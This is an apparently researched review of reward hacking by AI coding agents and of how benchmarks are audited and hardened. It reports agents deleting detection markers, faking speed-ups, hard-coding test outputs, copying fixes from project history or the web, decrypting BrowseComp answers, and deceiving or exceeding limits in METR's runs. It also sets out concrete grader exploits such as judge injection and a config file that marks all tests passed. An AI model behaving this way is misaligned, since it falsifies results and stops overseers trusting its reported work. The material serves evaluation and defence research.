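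Zhang and colleagues asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to fix this. To detect faked tool use, they had the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever a tool really ran. If the same markers appeared in text the model had written, the model was imitating the record of a tool call. On each task, an agent could earn up to 1 point for a log without faked tool use, and only then up to 1 more for using tools in all its calls to the model. The final score, at most 2, was the average over three SWE-bench tasks. Three tasks seemed enough because an agent that faked tool use on one would probably do so on others.

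After 150 iterations, two agents stood out. Agent 96 scored 1.67 without cheating. Its ancestors had first improved the logging to make faked tool use easier to recognise, then tried various remedies, such as deleting a claimed tool result from the text when no tool had run. Even this was only a partial solution, because the model could still make up results that the code then had to catch.

Number 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. One of them deleted the lines that wrote the markers and recorded tool calls in a different format, despite instructions not to change the markers. The detector found no markers and so reported no faked tool use, although the model still had the habit of faking it.

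Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agents during self-modification. This evidently helped, because agents hacked this way more often when they could see the code, though the paper gives no rates. It didn't prevent the hack, because the checker depended on markers from the agent's own code, which every agent could edit, so an agent could disable the checker without seeing it.

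The edit looks innocent. A comment in the new code describes it only as using a structured format instead of text markers, and a programmer tidying up the log might have written the same thing. It is impossible to tell from this whether the model "knew" that it was defeating a check. Because the search ranks agents by score, an agent with 2.0 ranks above one with 1.67 whatever the reason for the edit.

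The researchers caught the hack because the archive records every change to every agent, so a person could read the two modifications behind the perfect score. Sakana AI acknowledges that this case was easy to spot and that preventing such attempts needs more work. Two short edits are also much easier to read than the long series of changes that a successful search produces.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

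A few months earlier, Sakana AI had published results from a search that exploited its test, and outsiders discovered the exploit. Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer used language models to write *kernels* in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics chips. A kernel is a small program that carries out an operation such as a matrix multiplication. An evolutionary search generated many versions of each kernel and kept the fast ones that passed a correctness check. In February 2025, Sakana reported that some of its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard ones in PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for neural networks.

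Faster kernels would make AI training cheaper, so other programmers tried them. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels found that they were bogus. The search had produced some kernels that bypassed the correctness check by exploiting how the evaluation code used memory, so they could be extremely fast without producing the right answer.

Within days, Sakana published a statement admitting that evolutionary search with language models "can also find ways to trick the verification sandbox", as quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The company apologised and made its harness more robust. According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Ha told Nikkei Asia that the system had "cheated" and that preliminary results put the real improvement closer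 to 10% to 100%, which would make the kernels at most about twice as fast.

The team's later paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), describes problems beyond the memory exploit. The search had used tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark of 250 neural-network operations. The paper reports that the evaluation organisation METR had found faults in about 40 of these tasks. In some, the correct output values were so small that rounding errors could exceed them. In others, the output barely changed when the input did, so a kernel could skip most of the computation and still match it. Some of the PyTorch versions that kernels had to beat were needlessly slow, and the benchmark tested each kernel on inputs of only one size.

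Lange and colleagues ran a new version of their search on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times. When they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49. Individual kernels had reached fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. They then built a new benchmark, robust-kbench, which checks kernels with varied inputs and starting values and includes the computations needed for training. The search still found real improvements on this benchmark, making some operations up to 2.5 times as fast. Some of those kernels lost their advantage on input sizes that the search hadn't used, so the stricter benchmark did not eliminate overfitting to the search conditions.

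Sakana's original archive of about 30,000 kernels remained public, and later researchers had to clean it before using it. For each of 59 problems, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) inspected Sakana's fastest supposedly correct kernel for gaming. If a kernel failed, the researchers inspected the next fastest, until one passed or none were left.

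### How often is a higher score an empty one?

These cases show that a search can exploit its test, but not how often this happens. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop study, tried to measure the rate over thousands of runs. Researchers at the company Weco AI wrote the study and later reprinted it with a larger follow-up, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). Despite the workshop study's title, its agents improved a separate program rather than their own code. They did this for 100 steps, using a search that kept the versions that scored well.

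Zhao and colleagues gave every program a public score, which the agent saw and tried to raise, and a private score, which measured what a user would care about. On 43 KernelBench tasks, the public score was the speed of a kernel running alone, and the private score was the speed of training a whole neural network that used the kernel. On 10 tasks from ALE-Bench, a collection of difficult problems such as scheduling and packing, the public score came from a few test cases and the private score from the full set. They counted a run as reward hacking if the public score improved and the private score did not. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, and ran each combination of task, model and setting three times.

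By this definition, 73.8% of the KernelBench runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs were hacks. With no countermeasures, the KernelBench rate across the three models ranged from 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex to 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. On ALE-Bench, Claude had the lowest rate, at 33.3%, and GPT-5.1-Codex had the highest, at 55.7%, so the figures do not support a general ranking of the models by honesty.

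The definition is much broader than cheating, however. Suppose a kernel correctly performs an operation in half the time, but that operation takes up only 1% of the network's training time. Training becomes about 0.5% faster. Measurement noise could easily hide that gain, and the improved kernel would then count as a hack. On ALE-Bench, the researchers describe the hacking as overfitting to the public test cases. Some kernels did contain real exploits, such as switching off the calculations needed for training or working only for the input sizes in the test. The study doesn't report what share of the 73.8% these made up. Its figures are best read as the share of runs in which a rising score was misleading, for whatever reason.

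On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a public improvement exceeded the share with a private improvement by 26.4 percentage points after 10 search steps and by 57.8 points after 100. Some growth in this gap is expected, because only runs that raise the public score can count as hacks, and more runs do so over time. But if the later public gains had been sound, the private gains would have grown with them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the early steps find most of the legitimate improvements, so later steps increasingly select programs that exploit the test.

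The study also tried a cheap remedy. At certain points, the researchers showed the model the history of its search and asked whether it was exploiting the benchmark. If it answered yes, the warning went into its later prompts. The table gives the share of runs that counted as hacks:

| When the model reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
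| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best public score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Two of the settings reduced hacking on KernelBench by 17 to 19 points. But there is no obvious reason why reviewing 15% of steps should help when reviewing 10% or 20% does nothing, and the setting that worked best on KernelBench was the worst on ALE-Bench. The remedy needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. It also leaves the incentive to hack in place, since the search still keeps whichever program has the highest public score, even after a warning.

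*SpecBench* describes a case of this selection. The task was to write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a computer. At one point, OpenAI's coding agent Codex produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same search, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a table of 2,900 lines. Its new "compiler" looked up each test program in the table and produced the stored output. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it over the real compiler.

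Deliberate exploits like this were rare in *SpecBench*. A more typical failure was a database program that handled each type of query correctly but failed when a query combined several types. It passed all the visible tests, which checked one feature at a time, but only 35% of the hidden ones, which checked combinations. The agent had no signal that anything was missing. A search that selected programs by visible score would have rated both this program and the deliberate exploit as near-perfect.

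### Selecting on a hidden score

The same company later built a self-improving agent that became less prone to hacking as it evolved. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the agent improved other programs, such as machine-learning code, and a search rewrote the agent's own code to make it better at this. An agent saw only a public score while working on a task, but the search kept a rewritten agent only if its final programs did better on private data. A trick that raised only the public score would therefore not help an agent get selected.

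Over eight days, the search tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. On four benchmarks not used for selection, the final agent matched or beat an agent that people had developed over two years. Srikanth and colleagues then tested for reward hacking on kernel tasks, again comparing a kernel's speed alone with its effect on training a whole network. The first agent hacked in 55% of cases, an intermediate version in 39%, and the final one in 32%. The human-designed agent also hacked in 39%.

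The fall from 55% to 32% is a fall from 21 to 12 of only 38 cases. That is encouraging but far from conclusive, and 32% is still high. It is also unclear which rewrites caused the fall. One plausible cause is that the final agent reminded the model, in every request for code, that a hidden test would decide the score and that it should prefer general solutions. The agent also had a new rule that penalised suspiciously high scores, but when the researchers replayed the rule on later runs, it never changed which program the agent chose.

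One of the tests used in the search also had a faulty scoring script, which crashed on every test case if a single case failed. The final agent's code included a small patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation when it might have exploited it. But the fault lowered scores, so the search would have favoured the repair simply because it raised them. It would not have favoured repairing a fault that inflated scores.

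## What flaws let an agent score without doing the task?

Faults that inflate scores are common in agent benchmarks, and exploiting some of them takes no skill. τ-bench tests customer-service agents, and some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow to be changed. The agent should recognise this and refuse. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returns only empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent built on GPT-4o.

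Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a sound benchmark. *Task validity* means that an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the intended capability. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports a success if and only if the agent succeeded. The airline tasks lack task validity, because an agent that knows nothing about tickets can succeed at them. SWE-bench lacks outcome validity whenever a faulty patch passes all the tests. The researchers assessed ten popular benchmarks and found task validity flaws in seven and outcome validity flaws in seven.

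Some of these flaws lower scores. OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop computing, checked some answers against website details that had since changed. According to *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, this made agents' scores 28 points too low. Developers have more reason to look for flaws like this than for ones that inflate their scores, since fixing them raises their scores.

### Eight kinds of flaw

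Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) treated benchmarks as a computer security problem in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* They reviewed known cases of reward hacking and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes. The table gives a real example of each class. A *container* is an isolated software environment in which an agent or a grader runs, and an *LLM judge* is a language model that grades answers.

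| Flaw | Benchmark | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shared environment | SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | The tests run in the same container as the agent's patch, so files in the patch can interfere with them. |
| Answers within reach | NetArena (computer networks) | The public code includes 5,000 questions together with their answers. |
| Running the agent's code in the grader | AgentBench (mixed tasks) | The grader for database tasks executes some answers as program code. |
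| Persuadable judge | WebArena (web browsing) | The harness pastes the agent's answer straight into the judge's instructions, so an answer can tell the judge to pass it. |
| Weak matching | WebArena | Some tasks accept any answer that contains the right one, so a list of every number from 0 to 999 often passes. |
| Gaps in scoring logic | MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | If a submission makes the grader crash, it gets no score, and later steps don't treat a missing score as a failure. |
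| Trusting output that the agent controls | FrontierSWE (software engineering) | The harness reads the score from a file that the agent can write in advance. |
| Excess permissions | AgentBench | One container can control the host machine's other containers, although its tasks never require this. |

Before running the tests, the SWE-bench harness restores the project's own test files, so an agent gains nothing by editing them. But the harness leaves other files that the agent has created, and the testing program automatically loads any configuration file with a certain name. A nine-line configuration file can make that program report every test as passed. In the formula $S=c+(1-c)h$, this exploit makes $h$ almost 1, so the score is close to 100% whatever share $c$ of the tasks the agent can really solve.

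Flaws can also combine. Excess permissions rarely break a benchmark by themselves, but AgentBench has both excess permissions and a grader that runs answers as code, so an agent could take control of the machine running the benchmark with a single answer.

### What an audit can prove

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, an auditing system that runs on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, to find such flaws automatically. It first works out how a benchmark runs and scores agents, then searches the code for the eight classes of flaw. It then writes an exploit and runs it through the official harness to see what it scores. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation.

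BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. Its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. No single exploit covered all the tasks in the tenth, AgentBench, because they vary so much. Some of the same researchers had published a smaller audit a month earlier. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reported that the exploits in that audit scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks but only 73% on OSWorld. BenchJack later came close to 100% on OSWorld.

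The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor measure of how easy it is to exploit. Most of the 219 flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Flaws in scoring logic were numerous but usually took separate work to exploit in each task. A single shared environment, which was a rarer flaw, could be enough to pass a whole benchmark.

BenchJack can read the grader's code and its only purpose is to find exploits, so its results prove that an agent *could* get a high score without the intended capability. They don't prove that any published score is false, or show how often agents use such flaws unprompted. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examined the difference between what agents could exploit and what they did exploit in AutoLab, a benchmark in which 24 tasks could be passed by a shortcut. Several agents completed such tasks without using the shortcut.

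The same paper argues that a benchmark's validity cannot depend on agents choosing not to take a shortcut. This matters most when a search uses the benchmark to compare many versions of an agent, since only one of them has to take the shortcut.

Attackers who can't see the grader do less well. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models only the task descriptions and told them to pass the tasks without solving them. The models succeeded on 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) in five collections of command-line work, including 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. A follow-up paper, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), reports the same total of 3,632 successful hacks but spreads them over 409 tasks, 47 of them in Terminal-Bench 2.0, so the exact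 share is uncertain. Both Terminal-Bench counts are far below BenchJack's near-perfect score on Terminal-Bench, which came from one flaw common to the whole benchmark.

Many tasks could be hacked in more than one way. For example, one task was to set up a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. Some attackers installed empty packages with the right names. Others started a dummy process that looked like the display, or replaced the program that reports resolutions with one that printed the expected text. Blocking one of these tricks leaves the other two.

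### Looking up the answer

Answers are especially hard to keep out of an agent's reach when a benchmark is built on public software. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes how Poolside, which trains coding models, ran into this problem during a reinforcement-learning run. Over one weekend, its Laguna M.1 model gained 20 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a newer relative of SWE-bench, and reached about 64%. That score would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The team suspected a reward hack because other benchmarks showed no similar jump.

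As in SWE-bench, the agent gets a copy of a project from before the human fix. The copy came with the project's Git history, which records every change to the code and still included the later fix. In one log, the agent searched the history for a term from the task, found the fix and displayed it in full. Adams and colleagues found the same flaw in Multi-SWE-bench and in the code for building SWE-PolyBench, and a milder form in SWE-bench Multilingual.

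Poolside deleted the later history, but its agents then looked for the projects on GitHub. Blocking GitHub helped on the SWE-bench family of benchmarks, but it was awkward because the harness needed the site to install software and programmers have good reasons to read the code of libraries they use. After the block, agents tried web archives, other code-hosting sites and *package registries*, which distribute finished software, and they kept looking for new sources even though some attempts failed. In one run, an agent tried to download another version of the astronomy toolkit Astropy to read the function it was supposed to repair.

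Other companies' models did the same. One Terminal-Bench task is to work out a player's moves from a video of the text adventure *Zork I*. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 searched a video game speedrunning website for a list of the commands.

It isn't always clear whether a search is cheating. Another Terminal-Bench task involves path tracing, a method of drawing images by simulating rays of light. Poolside's agent searched for similar problems and found a small path-tracing program on its author's website. The program resembled what the task required but wasn't a copy of the answer. Adams and colleagues decline to call this cheating, because recognising that a new problem resembles a solved one is an important engineering skill. Whether it should count as a success depends on what the designers meant to measure. The search was good engineering if the aim was to get a working program written, but if they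 wanted to test whether the agent could work out the method alone, the instructions should have ruled out searching.

Poolside also added a sentence to the instructions for SWE-Bench Pro tasks that forbade using online solutions specific to the task or copying from the project's history. This reduced the hacking in a version of the model that was particularly prone to it, but didn't stop it. The sentence also tells the agent what counts as cheating, which makes it fair to penalise an agent that cheats anyway.

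In April 2026, the Terminal-Bench team reported that finding solutions online was the most common loophole on its leaderboard. The team distinguishes this from cheating by the people who submit agents, such as altering the benchmark or giving an agent information about particular tasks. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better grader can't prevent cheating by submitters, because a developer who controls the harness can bypass any check in it.

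A stricter harness works well when tasks don't need the web. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified without network access and deletes all history after the original bug report. Cursor, which makes a code editor, removes the whole history and restores it only for scoring. It also blocks network access except to approved package registries, although registries were among the places where Poolside's agents looked for answers. But some tasks need the web, such as the *Zork* task, which requires downloading a video. Removing web search also makes the tested agent differ from the one people use at work. Cursor therefore prefers tests based on private code, whose answers are not online, so agents can keep their usual tools.

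The history flaw also affected a published result. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1, an open coding model, claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Wang and colleagues report that the model copied about a quarter of its correct answers from fixes in the project history. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, the developers had used outdated containers that still included later changes. They reran the test in the official environment and got 76.2%, the figure in the *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026).

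A quarter of the correct answers would be about 20 of the original 81.4 points, but the score fell by only about 5 points once the model could no longer copy. The model could pass most of the copied tasks without copying, either by solving them or by remembering the fixes from training. Subtracting every copied answer would have given about 61%, which is much too low. Measuring what the model could do without the exploit required closing the loophole and running the test again. The 5-point drop still changed its ranking. In the technical report's comparison, 81.4% would have placed the model first, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.9%, but 76.2% ties it for fifth.

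### Do repairs hold?

The easiest defence is to look for flaws before releasing a benchmark. Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for this purpose. Its items include deleting data left over from earlier tasks, keeping the correct answers away from the agent and checking that an LLM judge agrees with people. When they applied it to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they reduced its overestimation of agents by 33 points. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) followed the same checklist for a benchmark in which agents try to improve published machine-learning methods. Pilot runs exposed shortcuts, so the final version hides the test data from the agent and has a separate agent compute the score with standard code.

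Wang and colleagues list 30 yes-or-no questions, with more emphasis on security. One item is to run an agent that returns nothing and investigate any task on which it scores above zero. This check would have exposed the flaw in τ-bench. But somebody has to go through the questions again after every revision, and a checklist covers only the kinds of flaw its authors already know about.

An automatic audit can go further, because a coding agent can patch the flaws it finds. When Wang and colleagues tried this, one round of patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but they ran BenchJack again on the patched benchmarks and it found new ones. The share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. The researchers blame the basic design of such benchmarks. If the agent and the grader share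 an environment, the agent can usually find another way to interfere, so the designers have to separate the two.

The researchers ran three rounds of patching and re-auditing on the four benchmarks that had responded well: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. The share of hackable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. This is good evidence that well-isolated benchmarks can be repaired, but zero means only that BenchJack found no further exploits, and a more capable agent might find some.

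A benchmark meant to guide an improving agent has to withstand agents stronger than those used to secure it. Zhong and colleagues tested this with a *hacker-fixer loop*, in which a hacker tries to pass a task without solving it, a fixer patches the grader against the exploit, and a solver checks that honest work still passes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the hacker and fixer, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked the patched graders. On KernelBench, Pro's attack success rate with publicly known exploits fell from 62% to zero. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the rate fell from 39% to 17% without hints, but only from 50% to 39% with known exploits.

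The hacker in the loop could read the grader's code, which helped it find less obvious exploits. KernelBench scores a kernel by dividing the standard version's running time by the new kernel's. In one attack, the hacker left its own kernel alone and secretly slowed down the standard version. This produced a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. Attackers who couldn't see the code didn't find this trick in any of their 49 attempts.

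Zeng and colleagues' system first copies only the agent's expected output files into a fresh environment and grades them there. It then runs a hacker-fixer loop for up to 15 rounds, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts by Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

| State of the benchmark | Honest attempts | Attacks without hints | Attacks with known exploits | Attacks by a model that can read the grader |
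|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Grader isolated | 94.4 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 |
| Isolated, then one repair based on up to 15 exploits | 93.8 | 24.5 | 15.4 | 83.3 |
| Isolated, then repeated attack and repair | 91.2 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 |

Isolation stopped most of the known exploits but hardly hindered an attacker who could read the grader, because the attacker could still exploit the way the grader checks the files it receives. Repeated repair worked better than a single repair because the hacker went on to attack each new patch. On a task from Astropy, the hacker disabled the function that the tests used to compare results. The fixer wrote a new comparison function, and the hacker tampered with that one too. The hacker later made up answers for specific test cases or skipped tests altogether, and each attack led to another patch.

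Later rounds helped less. The first two rounds reduced the success rate of attackers who could read the grader from 96% to 77%, while the last five reduced it only from 67% to 63%. Most agents in an evaluation can't see the grader, so the 12% success rate for attacks without hints is usually more relevant. But the code of many benchmarks is public, and an agent with web access could read it.

Stricter graders can also reject honest work. In their KernelBench experiment, Zhong and colleagues saved time by using a stored solution instead of a model as the solver. The stored solution never used the standard method for loading custom kernels, so they didn't notice when the fixer blocked that method. The final grader stopped every attack but also rejected every honest solution in the test. After a further repair, it accepted 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest solutions and still stopped the attacks.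 On Terminal-Bench, where the solver was a model, the pass rate for honest attempts fell from 76% to 65%. One patched grader rejected a legitimate fix for a statistical program because it differed from the stored solution. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, the honest pass rate fell by only about two points, because they also replayed known honest solutions after each patch. Without any such checks, it fell to 71%.

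Each repair also changes the test slightly, so earlier scores are not strictly comparable with later ones. Ordinary maintenance has the same effect. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* describes a revision of 28 of the 89 tasks, mostly for routine reasons such as changes in outside software or time limits that were too tight. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* recommends a new audit after every change to the tasks, the grader or the harness.

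The usual kind of grader cannot check some tasks. One Terminal-Bench task is to erase a file securely by overwriting its contents several times before deleting it. Inside a container, the result looks identical to an ordinary deletion, so Zhong and colleagues conclude that the designers would have to rebuild the test environment.

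## How often do capable agents exploit their tests, and is it getting worse?

A loophole inflates scores only if agents use it. Measured rates of exploitation range from zero to 95% of runs, and the rate for a single model can vary almost as widely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one benchmark, but on another it got answers in unintended ways on fewer than 1% of the questions. The rate depends heavily on the test, the instructions and what the researchers count as exploitation, so a figure means little without the details of how it was measured.

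### Telling a model not to cheat

In June 2025, METR published an experiment on whether instructions prevent reward hacking, and Rogero reproduces the results. With the original instructions, the model hacked in 80% of runs. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%. "Please do not reward hack" lowered it to 70%, as did a longer request with the explanation that Stanford researchers would use the code in work on Alzheimer's disease. When METR asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, the rate was 95%.

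All of these percentages are multiples of five, so each could come from as few as 20 runs. In that case, chance could easily explain the differences, and the 95% would be weak evidence that such a request backfires. But none of the requests came close to stopping the hacking.

METR found similar behaviour in a larger investigation, its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. In some runs that seemed to succeed on METR's longer tasks, the agent had hacked the evaluation or cheated in another way. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken similarly extreme actions to gain long-term power.

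The 80% figure for Opus 4.6 comes from this investigation and was measured on an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Rogero reports that Opus 4.6 tried elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. The figure counts attempts, whether or not they worked. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes another case from the investigation, in which an Anthropic agent exploited a loophole although it had been instructed not to cheat or use workarounds.

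### An evaluation without a usable result

Cheating can be so common that evaluators cannot tell how capable a model is. METR rates agents by their 50% *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that METR estimates the agent would complete half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

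The estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with the runs in which Sol cheated:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

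Counting a run as a failure underestimates Sol if it could have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success overestimates Sol if it could not. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It judged from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

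### Looking up the fix

Like the developers of IQuest-Coder-V1, Cursor closed the loophole and reran the test, this time with several leading models. Before that, according to Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, the company had a language model read 731 trajectories that Claude Opus 4.8 produced on SWE-bench Pro at its highest reasoning setting. Cursor gave the auditing model the task and the full trajectory, but not the patch's test result.

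It judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix. In 57% of all trajectories, the agent found the accepted change or the corrected file on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's history, because Cursor's copies of the tasks predated the repair that removes later changes from that history.

Sometimes the agent found a hint in its environment. One task, from a related benchmark, involved a bug in jq, a command-line tool. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the installed copy of jq, but that copy was newer than the fix, so the bug did not appear. The agent inferred that somebody had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

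Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro fell from 87.1% to 73.0% in Cursor's sealed harness, which removes the history and blocks most of the web. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus 4.8 would have lost about 55 points if it could not have solved any of the tasks whose fixes it retrieved. It lost 14, so it could apparently pass about three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the answer, though it may have remembered some of the fixes from training. The sealed harness also removes legitimate help, such as online documentation, so retrieved answers may account for less than the full 14 points.

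*Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at NVIDIA, found the same pattern in three open models. The researchers had three language models judge each trajectory and took a majority vote. People checked a sample and agreed with the vote in 87.8% of cases on whether the agent had attempted a shortcut. The researchers varied whether the agent could reach the web and whether its instructions included a paragraph on originality. This paragraph told the agent to work only from the project provided, and ruled out online sources, later changes in the project's history, remembered solutions and local caches. The table shows the results for one of the models, GLM-5.3-Flash, on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual, as percentages of runs.

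| Instructions | Web access | Attempted a shortcut | Passed with the help of a shortcut | Passed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 84.7 | 63.9 | 87.7 |
| Standard | No | 83.3 | 18.6 | 75.1 |
| With originality paragraph | Yes | 9.8 | 2.9 | 75.3 |
| With originality paragraph | No | 9.4 | 2.9 | 75.0 |

Blocking the web and adding the paragraph each lowered the score to about 75%, and doing both lowered it no further. Two such different measures are unlikely to produce the same score by chance, so about 12 points of the original score probably came from shortcuts. Blocking the web hardly changed how often the agent tried to find a shortcut. The other two models attempted shortcuts in 60.7% and 90.1% of runs with standard instructions and web access.

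The same three models also attempted DeepSWE, a benchmark of original tasks. They still tried shortcuts in 55.5% to 89.1% of runs with standard instructions, but shortcuts helped no more than 7.7% of runs pass. A high rate of attempts therefore doesn't always mean an inflated score.

Opus 4.6 decrypted the answers to BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The Decoder describes one such run, which Anthropic analysed in March 2026. The agent began with an ordinary search, then suspected that its question came from a benchmark. It went through a list of known benchmarks, rejected one after checking 122 of its questions, and identified BrowseComp. The public code contained the encryption method and the password, so the agent wrote a program to decrypt the answers. Its web tool could not read the encrypted file, but the agent found another copy on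 Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, and decrypted every answer.

Rogero counts two successful and 16 failed attempts of this kind, which barely affected the score. After improving its detection, Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions in the run where several copies of Opus 4.6 worked together. When researchers removed the leaks and reran those questions, the model still answered eight correctly, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic reports that a similar correction lowered the score of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 82.62% to 82.07%.

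### Are newer models worse?

Jain concludes that reward hacking is far more common in newer and more sophisticated models. The evidence is the gap between Cursor's standard and sealed harnesses, here on SWE-bench Multilingual with each model at its highest available setting:

| Model | Standard harness | Sealed harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
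| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |

Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the standard harness but by only 6.0 points in the sealed harness, where the models can't look things up, so about 60% of the apparent progress disappears. Jain acknowledges that the gap between harnesses doesn't grow from one GPT model to the other. A gap of one or two points on 300 tasks could also be noise, so the evidence for a trend comes mainly from the Claude models.

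Zhao and colleagues found the opposite trend in SpecBench. They define the reward hacking gap as an agent's pass rate on the visible tests minus its pass rate on the hidden ones. Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, but models with more general knowledge passed more of the hidden tests, so their gaps were smaller.

A more capable model could have a smaller gap in SpecBench and a larger one in Cursor's comparison without being any more or less willing to cheat. Most of the SpecBench gap comes from honest failures like the faulty database program, and more capable agents fail this way less often. The gap in Cursor's comparison could grow because copying a fix from the internet takes skill. The agent has to guess that a fix exists, find it and apply it correctly.

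*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured cheating separately from failure. It tested thirteen models on multi-step tasks such as searching logs, building data pipelines and speeding up programs. It used fixed rules to find shortcuts in the log of each run, such as reading the grader's private files or inventing the result of a skipped step, and a separate grader to check whether the answer was right. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

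Capability alone does not explain these differences. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 both completed about 88% of the tasks, but o3 used exploits in 11.8% of cases and Opus 4.5 in none. Release date does not explain them either. Among Anthropic's Sonnet models, the exploit rate rose from 0.6% for version 3.5 to 3.9% for version 3.7, then fell to zero for version 4.5.

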